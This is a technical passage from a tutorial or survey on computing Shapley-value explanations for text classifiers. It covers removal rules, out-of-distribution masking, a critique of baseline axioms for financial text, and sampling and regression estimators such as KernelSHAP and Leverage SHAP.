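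The name "SHAP" can refer to any of these three games. Lundberg and Lee defined it with the conditional expectation. Mosca and colleagues point out that in practice SHAP treats features as independent, which leads to the marginal game. The SHAP library's text masker uses a baseline game. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the conditional and marginal games coincide when the features are independent, but the words in a sentence are not independent.

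Conditional games can give credit to a word that the model does not use. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a review contains "brilliant" and 0 otherwise, and the review is "absolutely brilliant". Suppose also that the second word is "brilliant" in 10% of all two-word reviews, but in 50% of those that begin with "absolutely". Then $v(\varnothing)$ is 0.1, "absolutely" alone gives 0.5, and any coalition that contains "brilliant" gives 1. The Shapley value of "absolutely" is therefore $\tfrac12(0.5-0.1)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.2$, whereas it would be 0 with any fixed baseline.

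The null player axiom still holds here because "absolutely" changes $v$ by making "brilliant" more likely, even though it doesn't affect the classifier. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in a linear model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but the conditional game gave all seven nonzero scores. They warn that someone auditing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature. A score of 0.2 is still sensible if the question is how much a person who saw only "absolutely" would learn about the model's output.

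Conditional games also need a great deal of data when an analyst estimates the expectation from real texts, because few texts share even a handful of words in the same positions. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case in which no other example shares any feature value with the input. Every non-empty coalition then has the value $f(x)$, so all features get the same score regardless of the model. A language model can fill in the missing data, but the explanation then depends on the language model's predictions as well as the classifier's.

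Marginal games give zero to any word the classifier ignores, but they require running the classifier on broken text. If the random substitute is "We left before the end", removing "not" from the example produces "The film was the good", and removing "good" produces "The film was not end". TransSHAP's random replacement words cause the same problem. The scores also depend on $D$. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, conclude that a feature's Shapley value depends on the variance of its distribution as well as its mean, so two analysts who draw substitutes from different collections of reviews can get different scores for the same sentence.

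Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, argues that random and likely replacements both mislead. A BERT classifier labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative, and Lu's reference ranking lists "plot" as the second most important reason, after "confusing". When a language model filled the gaps around "is fun but", one result was "practice is fun but brief", which the classifier gave a 51% chance of being negative. Replacing "practice" with "plot" lowered that chance to 3%. Replacing "script" with "plot" in "script is fun but vague" lowered it from 82% to 71%. "Plot" looks like evidence against the negative label because the substitutes push the classifier towards that label.

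Lu's reference ranking is not ground truth, however. NLP researchers proposed rankings, and Lu chose among them with quantitative tests. The probabilities are stronger evidence, because they show that harmless-looking substitutes can change the output a lot. Lu recommends substitutes that carry no information about the label, so that $p(y\mid x'_i)=p(y)$, but acknowledges that this condition is necessary, not sufficient. A word such as "but" might meet it on its own and still change how the model processes everything after it.

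Sundararajan and Najmi favour the baseline game because it has its own uniqueness theorem. Their axioms apply to the model $f$ as well as to $v$. For example, a feature that $f$ ignores must score zero, and changing a feature's units must not change its score. They also correct Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness result, which needs symmetry as an extra condition. Without symmetry, an analyst could add the words in one fixed order and record each word's contribution, and those scores would satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency.

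The theorem assumes a baseline, so it can't show which one to use. Sundararajan and Najmi see some value in being free to choose. Someone explaining a refused loan can give the baseline the same age as the applicant, and the explanation will then attribute the refusal only to things the applicant could change. But a baseline can also produce strange inputs. Their example is an image with some of its pixels turned black. A sentence full of mask tokens is strange in much the same way.

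### Inputs the model never learned to handle

An input is *out-of-distribution* if it is unlike the data on which a model trained. Most removal rules produce such inputs. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains why this matters, using the example of a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. If an analyst removes a word by replacing it with the mask token, each explanation compares the model's prediction for the word with its output for the mask token alone. The training data never contained that input, so the output used in every explanation depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings.

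Hase and colleagues accept that the output is a fact about the model, wherever it came from. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and here part of the explanation reflects the random seed.

They then compared how much accuracy drops under five removal rules. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models (RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT) on each of two datasets, SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) and SNLI (sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other), and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. Accuracy dropped least when they blocked attention or inserted the mask token. With BERT on the film reviews, zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token. With RoBERTa on the same data, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention. Averaging over a language model's proposals was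 regularly more than 10 points worse than the best rule.

Accuracy is only a rough measure of how unnatural an input is. A language model's proposals are probably the most natural texts in the comparison, but their added words can change the correct label. If a proposal turns "not good" into "not bad", a classifier that correctly answers "positive" is marked wrong because the original label was negative. The results are therefore better evidence against zero vectors than against sampling.

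Changing the model's training mattered more than changing the rule for removing words. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on reduced inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the gaps between the rules almost disappeared. Ordinary test accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

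Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use a similar method called *masked fine-tuning*. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask the other half at random rates between 0% and 100%, so the model is trained on coalitions of every size. Across 16 datasets, RoBERTa performed as well on intact text as after ordinary fine-tuning, though it needed somewhat longer training and sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic reasoning tasks.

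Madsen and colleagues also tested whether masked inputs were out-of-distribution. The test compares the model's internal vectors for a masked text with those for validation texts that went through the same random masking, and gives a low p-value when the masked text's vectors are unusual. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, Madsen and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning on the small training set didn't fully erase what the model had learned about the mask token. Passing means only that the test found no difference, which doesn't prove that the masked inputs are in-distribution.

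It is less certain whether masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful. Madsen and colleagues argue that it does, but they didn't measure faithfulness on ordinarily trained models because they consider the measurement invalid there. Their method also needs a mask token, which decoders usually lack. They suggest telling an instruction-following model in the prompt that some text may be redacted, but they didn't test this.

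Training on masked text also changes the value function. A classifier that learns labels from randomly masked reviews does best if it outputs the probability of each label given the remaining words, so its value function moves towards the conditional one. Such a model might learn that "absolutely ___" usually belongs to a positive review, and the explanation would then credit "absolutely". This credit reflects the model's real behaviour, but perhaps only when the next word is missing. The explanation also applies only to the retrained model, so it is of little use for understanding the deployed model unless the two are the same.

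*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) treats the distortion from mask tokens and zero vectors as a calibration problem. It adjusts the model's outputs after training without changing the weights, which takes much less computation than retraining. For a two-class model explained in log odds, however, a simple adjustment wouldn't be enough to correct the ranking of words. Multiplying the log odds of every coalition by one number and adding another multiplies every Shapley value by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same (or reverses, if the factor is negative). To change the ranking in any other way, the correction has to treat some coalitions differently from others.

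### A defence of baselines for financial text

Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness theorem is about numerical features, but words have no units or natural order. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) try to extend the case for baseline games to financial text. They allow a partial order, in which "strong" ranks above "weak" but "strong" and "solid" may have no ranking between them. They also propose axioms that match what a finance professional would expect of an explanation.

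Their main examples use FinBERT, and the output is the probability of positive sentiment minus that of negative sentiment. "The company reported strong earnings for this quarter" scores 0.94, and their baseline, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scores −0.04. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". When "stable" replaces "strong", the sentence scores 0.87, and the values are 0.57 for "stable", 0.34 for "earnings" and approximately zero for "for this quarter".

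One axiom requires that a word's score not be negative if replacing the baseline word with the actual word never lowers the output in any context. Another requires that if one word gives at least as high an output as another in every context, it must score at least as high in the same sentence. Other axioms cover diminishing and increasing effects, comparisons between two words in one model, and comparisons of one word across two models. Baseline Shapley values satisfy all six axioms but fail a seventh, which compares different words across different models.

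The proofs are correct, but they establish little. A baseline Shapley value is a weighted average of the changes in output when the actual word replaces the baseline word. If none of those changes is negative, the average can't be negative either, which proves the first axiom. This argument works for every baseline, so the axioms can't help anyone choose one. They don't single out the Shapley value either. Leave-one-out with the same baseline is one of the changes being averaged, so it also satisfies all six axioms, though it lacks the efficiency property.

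The conditions are also much harder to satisfy than the examples suggest. "Strong" would have to raise the score or leave it unchanged in every context, including "The company did not report ___ earnings". Chen and Guo rely on the usual meaning of words instead of checking every context, which would be impossible for a model like FinBERT.

In one case, Chen and Guo's numbers suggest that the condition fails. They use the diminishing-effects axiom to explain why "stable" gains 0.57 over no adjective, while "strong" gains only about 0.38 more. The axiom requires the gain from "stable" to "strong" to be no larger than the gain from no adjective to "stable" in every context, including sentences with "financial statement" instead of "earnings".

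The difference between two words' Shapley values is the average difference in output between having only one of them and having only the other. It is 0.90 for "strong" and "earnings", and 0.23 for "stable" and "earnings". The texts with "earnings" and no adjective are the same in both calculations, so next to "financial statement", "strong" must score 0.67 higher than "stable" on average. The maximum score is 1, so "stable" averages at most 0.33 there. The baseline scores −0.04, so the step from no adjective to "stable" is at most about 0.37, well below the 0.67 step from "stable" to "strong". The first step could be as large as the second only if "this quarter" made the neutral baseline sharply negative, which is unlikely given its near-zero scores. The published values do show a diminishing effect, but the axiom can't be the reason.

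Chen and Guo's larger experiment makes a better case for its method of removing text than for its risk scores. GPT-5.2 read the risk section of a company's annual report and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10. Each player was a heading with all the text beneath it. Deletion suits units of this size because a report without one heading is still readable. An average report has about five headings, so it needs only 32 coalitions. Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report scored 10, of which credit risks contributed 4.04 and market and liquidity risks 2.75. They treat this as a success because the bank collapsed in March 2023. However, GPT-5.2's training data very probably covered the collapse, and Wells Fargo, which didn't collapse, also scored 10.

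For the shoe company Crocs, they also use the previous year's report as a baseline. This shows how each heading's changes since that report affected the risk score. An empty baseline gives each heading's share of the whole score.

### How to recognise a bad removal rule

The easiest check is to remove every player and look at the output. With no words left, the output should reflect only how common each class is. In Madsen and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning failed this check because it was less accurate on fully masked texts than always choosing the most frequent class. The mask row in the table for "The film was not good" has a similar fault. With both "not" and "good" masked, its log odds are −1, a 27% chance of positive sentiment. If the training reviews were evenly split, "The film was" gives no reason to lean negative. The two words then share −2 instead of −3,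 because the other −1 is counted in the base value.

It helps to repeat the check on inputs of different lengths. Length is the only information left in a fully masked text, so if the output changes sharply between 10 masks and 100, the model is reacting to the masks themselves.

A biased $v(\varnothing)$ matters mainly because it suggests that the values of other coalitions may be biased too. The empty coalition enters every player's Shapley value with the same weight, $1/n$, so an error there alone shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change their order. But a text with only one or two words left is almost as unnatural, and errors on such texts can differ from word to word. A good $v(\varnothing)$ also doesn't guarantee that the other coalitions are natural. Chen and Guo chose a baseline that scores close to zero, yet their coalitions include the unnatural sentence "The company reported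 stable financial statement".

The analyst should therefore also remove random portions of many texts, as Hase and colleagues did, and record the predicted classes as well as the accuracy. If the predictions drift towards "negative" for both positive and negative reviews, the removal rule is itself biasing them. If there is time to fine-tune a second copy with a different random seed, comparing the two copies on the same reduced texts will show how much $v$ depends on the seed. Copies that agree on full texts but disagree on reduced ones will produce different explanations for the same predictions.

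Finally, the explanation is worth computing under a second removal rule. Blocking attention and inserting the mask token are a sensible pair for an ordinarily trained BERT classifier, since they did best in Hase and colleagues' comparison. In the table for "The film was not good", "not" is strongly negative under all five rules, while "good" changes sign. An analyst could report the direction of "not" with some confidence, but would have to name the removal rule beside any score for "good".

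## Estimating the values with a limited number of model runs

Computing an explanation under a second removal rule doubles the number of model runs, and a single explanation already takes many. An exact answer for a text of 15 words takes $2^{15}=32{,}768$ runs, one for each coalition. For 30 words it takes more than a billion. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023), each run of a BERT classifier took about 17 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. At that speed, the 15-word text would take nine minutes and the 30-word text about seven months.

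Most explanations of longer texts therefore use a sample of coalitions, which adds sampling error. A larger sample reduces this error, but not the error caused by a bad removal rule.

### Sampling random orderings

The Shapley value is an average over all orderings of the players, so the simplest estimate is an average over a random sample of them. *Permutation sampling* works as follows:

1. Shuffle the players into a random order.
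2. Start with the empty coalition, add the players one at a time in that order, and run the model after each addition.
3. Credit each player with the change in output when it arrives.
4. Repeat for $m$ random orderings and average each player's changes.

If the orderings are $R_1,\dots,R_m$, the estimate is

$$\hat\phi_i=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[v(P_i^{R_j}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{R_j})\right].$$

Every ordering starts with the empty coalition and ends with the full one, so $m$ orderings take at most $m(n-1)+2$ runs. For 30 words and 25 orderings, the limit is 727 runs.

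The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its errors average to zero over repeated samples. It also satisfies efficiency exactly for any sample size, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

In the "not very good" example, suppose the sample contains only the order "not, very, good" and its reverse. The first order gives −1 to "not", 0 to "very" and −2 to "good". The reverse gives −6, 1 and 2. The averages are −3.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly sum to −3. But the true values are −3.17, −0.17 and 0.33, so the estimate for "very" has the wrong sign.

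Reversing an order is still a good idea because it splits the effect of each two-word interaction equally. In any one order, the word added later gets the whole effect. Each word is the later one once across an order and its reverse, so each gets half on average, which is its Shapley share. The remaining error comes only from interactions among three or more words. In this example, the three-word interaction is −2. "Good" gets all of it in the first order and "not" gets all of it in the reverse, so they average −1 each and "very" gets 0. The correct share is −2/3 each, and this difference accounts for the whole error.

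With $m$ independent orderings, the standard error of a score is $\sigma_i/\sqrt m$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the player's marginal contribution across orderings. For "very", $\sigma_i$ is 0.69 and the score is only −0.17, so a 95% interval of typical width would exclude zero only after about 65 random orderings. This game has just six different orderings, and with so few it is better to list them all. In longer texts, words with small scores still need many orderings. If two words' contributions vary equally but one has half the score of the other, the sign of the smaller score takes four times as many orderings to establish.

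### KernelSHAP as a regression

Permutation sampling uses each model run inefficiently because each output contributes to at most two marginal contributions, those of the word just added and the word added next. An estimator could use every run for every word by comparing the suitably weighted average output of coalitions with the word to that of coalitions without it. However, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, explain that the variance of such an estimate depends on the size of the outputs, which is usually much larger than the differences between neighbouring coalitions.

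KernelSHAP reuses every run in a better way, by fitting a linear model. It looks for scores that add up, within each coalition, to roughly that coalition's value. The full problem is to minimise

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n}w(|S|)\left[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\right]^2$$

subject to $\sum_j\phi_j=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, where a coalition of size $s$ has the weight

$$w(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

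Here $\binom ns$ is the number of coalitions of size $s$. With ten words, a coalition of one word has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, so, as Eggen and colleagues note, KernelSHAP always includes both. Their values determine what the scores must add up to.

With three words, all six remaining coalitions have the same weight, 1/3, and one can solve the example by hand. Because the scores must sum to −3, asking "not" and "very" to add up to −1 is the same as asking "good" to equal −2. Each word then has two targets, which are its contributions when it arrives first and when it arrives last:

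| Word | Arriving first | Arriving last | Average | Average plus 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | −1 | −6 | −3.5 | −3.17 |
| very | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| good | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.33 |

Without the constraint on the total, the averages would fit these targets best, but they sum to −4. Least squares divides the missing 1 equally among the three words, which gives the Shapley values.

The same thing happens for any number of players. At the minimum, the sum of weighted errors over the coalitions that contain $i$ must be the same for every player $i$. Otherwise, moving a little credit from one player to another would improve the fit. Comparing this condition for players $i$ and $j$ removes every coalition that contains both of them or neither, and leaves

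$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\left[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})\right].$$

Subtracting the Shapley formula for $j$ from the formula for $i$ gives the same expression. The regression scores and the Shapley values therefore have the same difference between every pair of players. They also have the same total, so they are equal. The particular form of $w(s)$ makes the fractions match. The constant $n-1$ in the numerator multiplies every weight, so it doesn't affect the solution.

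This proof assumes that the regression includes all the coalitions. In practice, KernelSHAP samples coalitions with probability proportional to their weights and fits the regression only to the model's outputs for that sample. The scores still add up to the right total, but they depend on the sample and are slightly biased. According to Musco and Witter's *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), Covert and Lee developed an unbiased version in 2021 but found that it performed worse than the original.

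KernelSHAP uses only the model's outputs, which Mosca and colleagues give as the reason it is the slowest method in the original SHAP framework. DeepSHAP, a variant for neural networks, is considerably faster because it relies on assumptions about how the network's layers combine.

### Getting more accuracy from the same number of runs

*Paired sampling* improves the estimates with little extra computation. Whenever the sample includes a coalition, it also includes the complement, which is the coalition of all the other players. In "not very good", for example, "not" is paired with "very good". Because the total is fixed, fitting both is equivalent to fitting the average of what "not" adds to an empty text and what it adds to "very good". This splits two-word interactions evenly, just as a reversed ordering does. In Musco and Witter's experiments, pairing cut the error of their estimator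 by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size.

Avoiding running the same coalition twice also helps. The SHAP library does this by including every coalition of a given size if the budget allows. For a 20-word text, 40 coalitions contain or omit exactly one word, and 380 contain or omit exactly two. A budget of 200 coalitions therefore covers the first group but only a sample of the rest. Musco and Witter found that avoiding repeats typically halved the error with few features and made little difference with many.

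Their method, Leverage SHAP, also changes how often each coalition size is sampled. A *leverage score* measures how much a data point can influence a regression. Musco and Witter prove that a coalition of $s$ out of $n$ words has a leverage score of $1/\binom ns$, so sampling by these scores makes every size equally likely. KernelSHAP favours very small and very large coalitions. With 20 words, about 30% of its draws contain only one word or all but one, compared with 11% under Leverage SHAP. Leverage SHAP adjusts the regression weights to compensate, so it still estimates the Shapley values.

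Musco and Witter compared the estimators on eight tabular datasets, using tree-based models whose exact Shapley values they could calculate. They report the squared error divided by the squared size of the true values. On Communities, the dataset with the largest errors, ten model runs per feature gave a mean of 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the SHAP library's optimised version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. The square roots of these figures give errors of about 34%, 15% and 12% of the size of the true values.

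Leverage SHAP also has an accuracy guarantee. With a number of runs roughly proportional to $n\log n+n/\epsilon$, its relative squared error is very likely to be at most $\epsilon\gamma$. Here $\gamma$ measures how badly the best additive scores fit the game, and when it is zero, the players don't interact. It is the weighted squared error of the best fit, divided by the weighted squared size of that fit after subtracting each player's equal share of the total.

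In the "not very good" example, $\gamma$ is about 1.5, so the interactions that the scores can't reproduce have a larger effect than what the scores can reproduce. Musco and Witter found that all the regression-based estimators became less accurate as $\gamma$ increased. Text with negation and idioms could therefore need more runs than tabular data with the same number of features. Chen and colleagues have since proved similar guarantees for KernelSHAP itself.

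Witter and colleagues take the regression idea further by using the additivity axiom. They fit a simple function $f$ to the sampled outputs, calculate its Shapley values exactly, and use sampling only for what $f$ missed:

$$\phi_i(v)=\phi_i(f)+\phi_i(v-f).$$

If $f$ approximates $v$ well, the remainder $v-f$ is small and so is the sampling error. $f$ can be nonlinear, such as a set of decision trees, because fast algorithms can compute the Shapley values of trees exactly. Witter and colleagues divide the sampled coalitions into ten parts, fit $f$ on nine of them, estimate the remainder on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. This *cross-fitting* makes the estimates unbiased, because they never correct a function using the coalitions it was fitted to.

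Their experiments covered eight tabular datasets, with 40 model runs per feature for every method:

| Estimator | Mean relative squared error |
|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 |
| Regression-adjusted, linear | 0.00054 |
| Regression-adjusted, trees | 0.00014 |

The tree version has less than a third of the error of Leverage SHAP, but the comparison favors it because, for datasets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was a random forest, which trees can approximate easily. The tree version also does worse than KernelSHAP when few model runs are allowed, because it has too few outputs to learn from.

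Results on neural networks support this caution. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) compared the estimators with exact values for networks on larger tabular problems than exact methods could previously handle. Leverage SHAP again beat KernelSHAP, while the tree version's accuracy varied sharply between datasets. None of these comparisons used text, so for a transformer classifier, choosing Leverage SHAP or a paired KernelSHAP is safer than relying on the tree version's advantage.

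### How much the top words change with the random seed

Yang and colleagues measured the problem on two BERT text classifiers, one for the sentiment of Yelp reviews and one for MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. For each classifier, they ran every estimator five times on 500 texts, using different random seeds. They then compared the resulting token rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

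| Estimator | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: top-5 tokens in common | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: top-5 tokens in common | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 runs | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 runs | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 runs | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20.4 |
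| KernelSHAP, 8,000 runs | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89.5 |
| Permutation sampling, 25 orderings | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128.1 |

With 200 model runs, a common number in earlier research, two explanations of the same Yelp review that differed only in their random seed shared on average about one of their top five tokens. Even with 8,000 runs, more than one of the five differed. Explanations were already much less stable for 20-token texts than for shorter ones, and stability generally kept declining with length.

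The last row is not an equal-budget comparison, because each of the 25 samples is a complete ordering, so a text of 200 tokens would need almost 5,000 runs. Yang and colleagues call permutation sampling the most stable estimator, but that depends on the measure. KernelSHAP with 8,000 runs agreed better on the top five tokens in both datasets and took less time. Permutation sampling had a clear advantage only in the full ranking of Yelp tokens, including those that hardly matter.

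A small average error doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. On Yelp, KernelSHAP with 25 runs had a mean squared difference between seeds that rounded to 0.00, yet the rankings from different seeds were practically unrelated. If most scores are close to zero, tiny errors can change their order. A text with more than 25 tokens also has more unknown scores than 25 runs can determine, so many sets of scores fit the sample equally well and the software has to select one.

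Yang and colleagues attribute the instability to short phrases that have a large effect on the label. A random sample of coalitions may contain few that keep such a phrase intact, and the number of possible phrases grows with the length of the text. This explanation is consistent with $\gamma$, since a phrase that affects the label only as a whole is an interaction. However, the KernelSHAP they describe draws coalitions independently, without pairing. The newer estimators might reach the same stability with fewer runs, though probably not with 200 runs on a long review.

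### Training a model to predict the scores

Restaurant reviews tend to use the same emotional words, so the explanation of one review helps predict the explanation of the next. Yang and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the Shapley values from the text alone. They call this an *amortized* model because it spreads the computation used for sampling over all the texts it later explains.

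Their predictor is a BERT model with a linear layer that turns each token's final vector into one number. They first estimate reference scores $\phi_i^{\text{ref}}$ for a set of training texts, using 25 orderings per text. Training then minimises the mean squared error

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i^{\text{ref}}\right)^2$$

over those texts. A new text needs one pass through the predictor and no runs of the classifier, which takes less than 50 milliseconds. That is up to 60 times faster than KernelSHAP with 200 runs.

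Yang and colleagues found that about 5,000 training texts were enough for the predictor to perform well on Yelp. Computing the reference scores for that many texts, at 184 seconds each, would take nearly 11 days on one GPU. The predictor would start to save time after about 27,500 texts compared with running KernelSHAP 2,000 times per text, or after about 270,000 compared with running it 200 times. The analyst also has to repeat this preparation for every new classifier.

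The predictor is moderately accurate. Its rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.61 on Yelp and 0.42 on MNLI, compared with 0.24 and 0.35 for KernelSHAP with 200 runs. It did about as well as permutation sampling with three random orderings per text on Yelp (0.60) and two on MNLI (0.41). When Yang and colleagues masked the top-scored tokens, the classifier's accuracy fell more with the predictor's rankings than with those from 200 runs of KernelSHAP, but less than with those from 2,000.

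A trained predictor gives the same scores every time, whatever seed is used at the explanation stage. But the scores still vary with the training seed, and someone who uses a single predictor can't see that variation. When Yang and colleagues retrained the predictor on the same data with a different seed, the rank correlation between the two predictors' scores was only 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. With a tenth of the training data, it was 0.40 and 0.45.

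The predictor can also be a starting point for sampling. With two orderings added per text, its correlation on Yelp rose to 0.64, compared with 0.52 for two orderings alone. With five orderings, the advantage almost disappeared (0.71 against 0.69). The published algorithm adds the predicted scores to the contributions from $m$ orderings and divides by $m$, which makes the totals too large. Dividing by $m+1$ would give a proper average without changing the ranking.

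FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues proposed in 2021, does without reference scores. It puts the predictor's scores directly into KernelSHAP's objective and minimises the average of

$$\left[v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j\in S}\hat\phi_j\right]^2$$

over many inputs, with coalitions drawn in proportion to $w(|S|)$. By the earlier proof, the minimum is at the exact Shapley values if the predictor is flexible enough and its scores have the right total. ViT Shapley uses the same objective for image transformers.

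Yang and colleagues adapted FastSHAP to text as a baseline, but it performed poorly, with rank correlations of 0.18 on Yelp and 0.23 on MNLI. The classifier and the predictor had to share GPU memory, which left room for only 32 coalitions per text. Training was unstable and took three days. Yang and colleagues argue that such a predictor learns to imitate KernelSHAP with 32 runs. That may be too harsh, because if each training step draws new coalitions, using few of them makes training noisier but doesn't change the target. A better optimisation method could therefore improve the result.

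These predictors also differ in whether they enforce efficiency. Yang and colleagues describe no constraint on the total, so their scores need not sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. FastSHAP and ViT Shapley can enforce it by adding the same correction to every score:

$$\hat\phi_i+\frac1n\left[v(N)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j}\hat\phi_j\right].$$

The same correction would work for Yang and colleagues' predictor and would take two classifier runs. It can't increase the total squared error, because the true scores have the same sum as the corrected ones. But it leaves the ranking unchanged even when the ranking is wrong, and it makes an inaccurate explanation look more trustworthy to anyone who checks the sum.

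### Can exact values be cheaper?

For some models, Shapley values can be calculated much faster than by listing every coalition. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time for baseline and marginal games grows only polynomially for decision trees, linear regression and weighted automata, which are simple models of sequences. The difficulty also depends on the removal rule. For decision trees, computing the values for conditional games is NP-hard if the distribution comes from a finite dataset, which means that a fast general algorithm would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

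Shapley values are hard to compute for neural networks, even with a fixed baseline. Suppose a network outputs 1 if the word "please" is present and the other words present satisfy some logical formula, and 0 otherwise. Adding "please" raises the output from 0 to 1 if the other words satisfy the formula and leaves it at 0 if they don't. Its Shapley value is therefore positive if any combination of words satisfies the formula, and zero if none does. Computing that value would settle whether the formula has a solution, which is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. Even an estimate guaranteed to be within 50% of the true value would settle it, because the estimate would be zero exactly when the true value is zero. Musco and Witter point out that such relative-error guarantees are NP-hard to obtain.

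Marzouk and colleagues prove hardness for several feed-forward and recurrent networks, but their summary of results doesn't include transformers. The construction should carry over, since every transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, provided that the token vectors are wide enough to record which words are present. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, 2025) shows that for *binarized* networks, which are restricted to two-valued components, exact SHAP becomes tractable when width is fixed but stays hard even when depth is constant. This suggests that making a language model shallower wouldn't by itself make its exact Shapley values easy to compute.

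These theorems cover the worst case, so they don't rule out fast answers for particular models and inputs. Boetius and colleagues look for such cases with software that can prove upper and lower bounds on a network's output over a whole group of inputs. Their method, VeriSHAP, divides the coalitions into groups, bounds the marginal contribution within each group, and combines the bounds using the Shapley weights. It then splits the groups until the upper and lower bounds are close enough.

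In the three-word example, the marginal contributions of "not" range from −6 to −1, so its Shapley value must lie between those numbers. We can narrow this range by splitting the coalitions into those with "good" and those without it. Each group has a total weight of 1/2. Without "good", the contribution of "not" is always −1. With "good", it is between −6 and −4. The Shapley value must therefore lie between $\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(-6)=-3.5$ and $\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(-4)=-2.5$. The method saves time because it doesn't need to split the group without "good" any further.

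For an image classifier with 64 blocks of pixels as players, VeriSHAP found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds, although the game has more than $10^{19}$ coalitions. It could do this because the classifier's output stayed constant across many of them. On tabular data, it computed exact values for up to $2^{25}$ coalitions, and the time depended on the dataset as well as the number of features. It failed to find tight bounds within ten minutes on three datasets with fewer than 60 features.

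The networks in these tests were small, and smooth activation functions slowed the method. On one dataset, computing exact values took 25 seconds for a piecewise-linear network and 670 seconds for one with tanh activations. Attention weights use exponentials and products of vectors, so proving tight bounds for a full-size language model would probably be much harder. For now, the method is more useful for checking estimators on small networks than for explaining BERT.

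### Setting a budget

If the text has no more than about 15 players, it is usually best to calculate every coalition and have no sampling error at all. Merging words into phrases or sentences can bring a longer text within this limit, and there are also ways to restrict which coalitions count. Otherwise, the analyst can choose the number of runs as follows:

1. Time a few hundred model runs to find out how many are affordable for each text.
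2. Split a first budget into about ten repetitions with different random seeds, and save every coalition's output. Each repetition should have several times as many runs as there are players, so that the regression has a unique solution.
3. For each word, calculate the mean score and the standard deviation $s$ across the repetitions. With ten repetitions, an approximate 95% interval is the mean plus or minus $2.26\,s/\sqrt{10}$.
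4. Compare the top five words between repetitions. Two random rankings of $n$ words share $K^2/n$ of their top $K$ words on average, so for 50 words the overlap by chance is half a word out of five.
5. If the intervals are too wide or the overlap is too low, increase the budget. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes about four times as many.
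6. For the final scores, combine all the saved outputs in one regression. Averaging ten small KernelSHAP regressions would keep the bias of the small samples.

The overlap in step 4 measures the stability of one repetition, not of the combined result. Comparing the ranking from the first five repetitions with the ranking from the last five gives a better estimate of the combined result's stability, but still slightly underestimates it because each ranking uses only half of the runs. Permutation sampling doesn't need separate repetitions, because each ordering already gives an independent estimate. If the analyst samples each ordering together with its reverse, each pair counts as one independent estimate.

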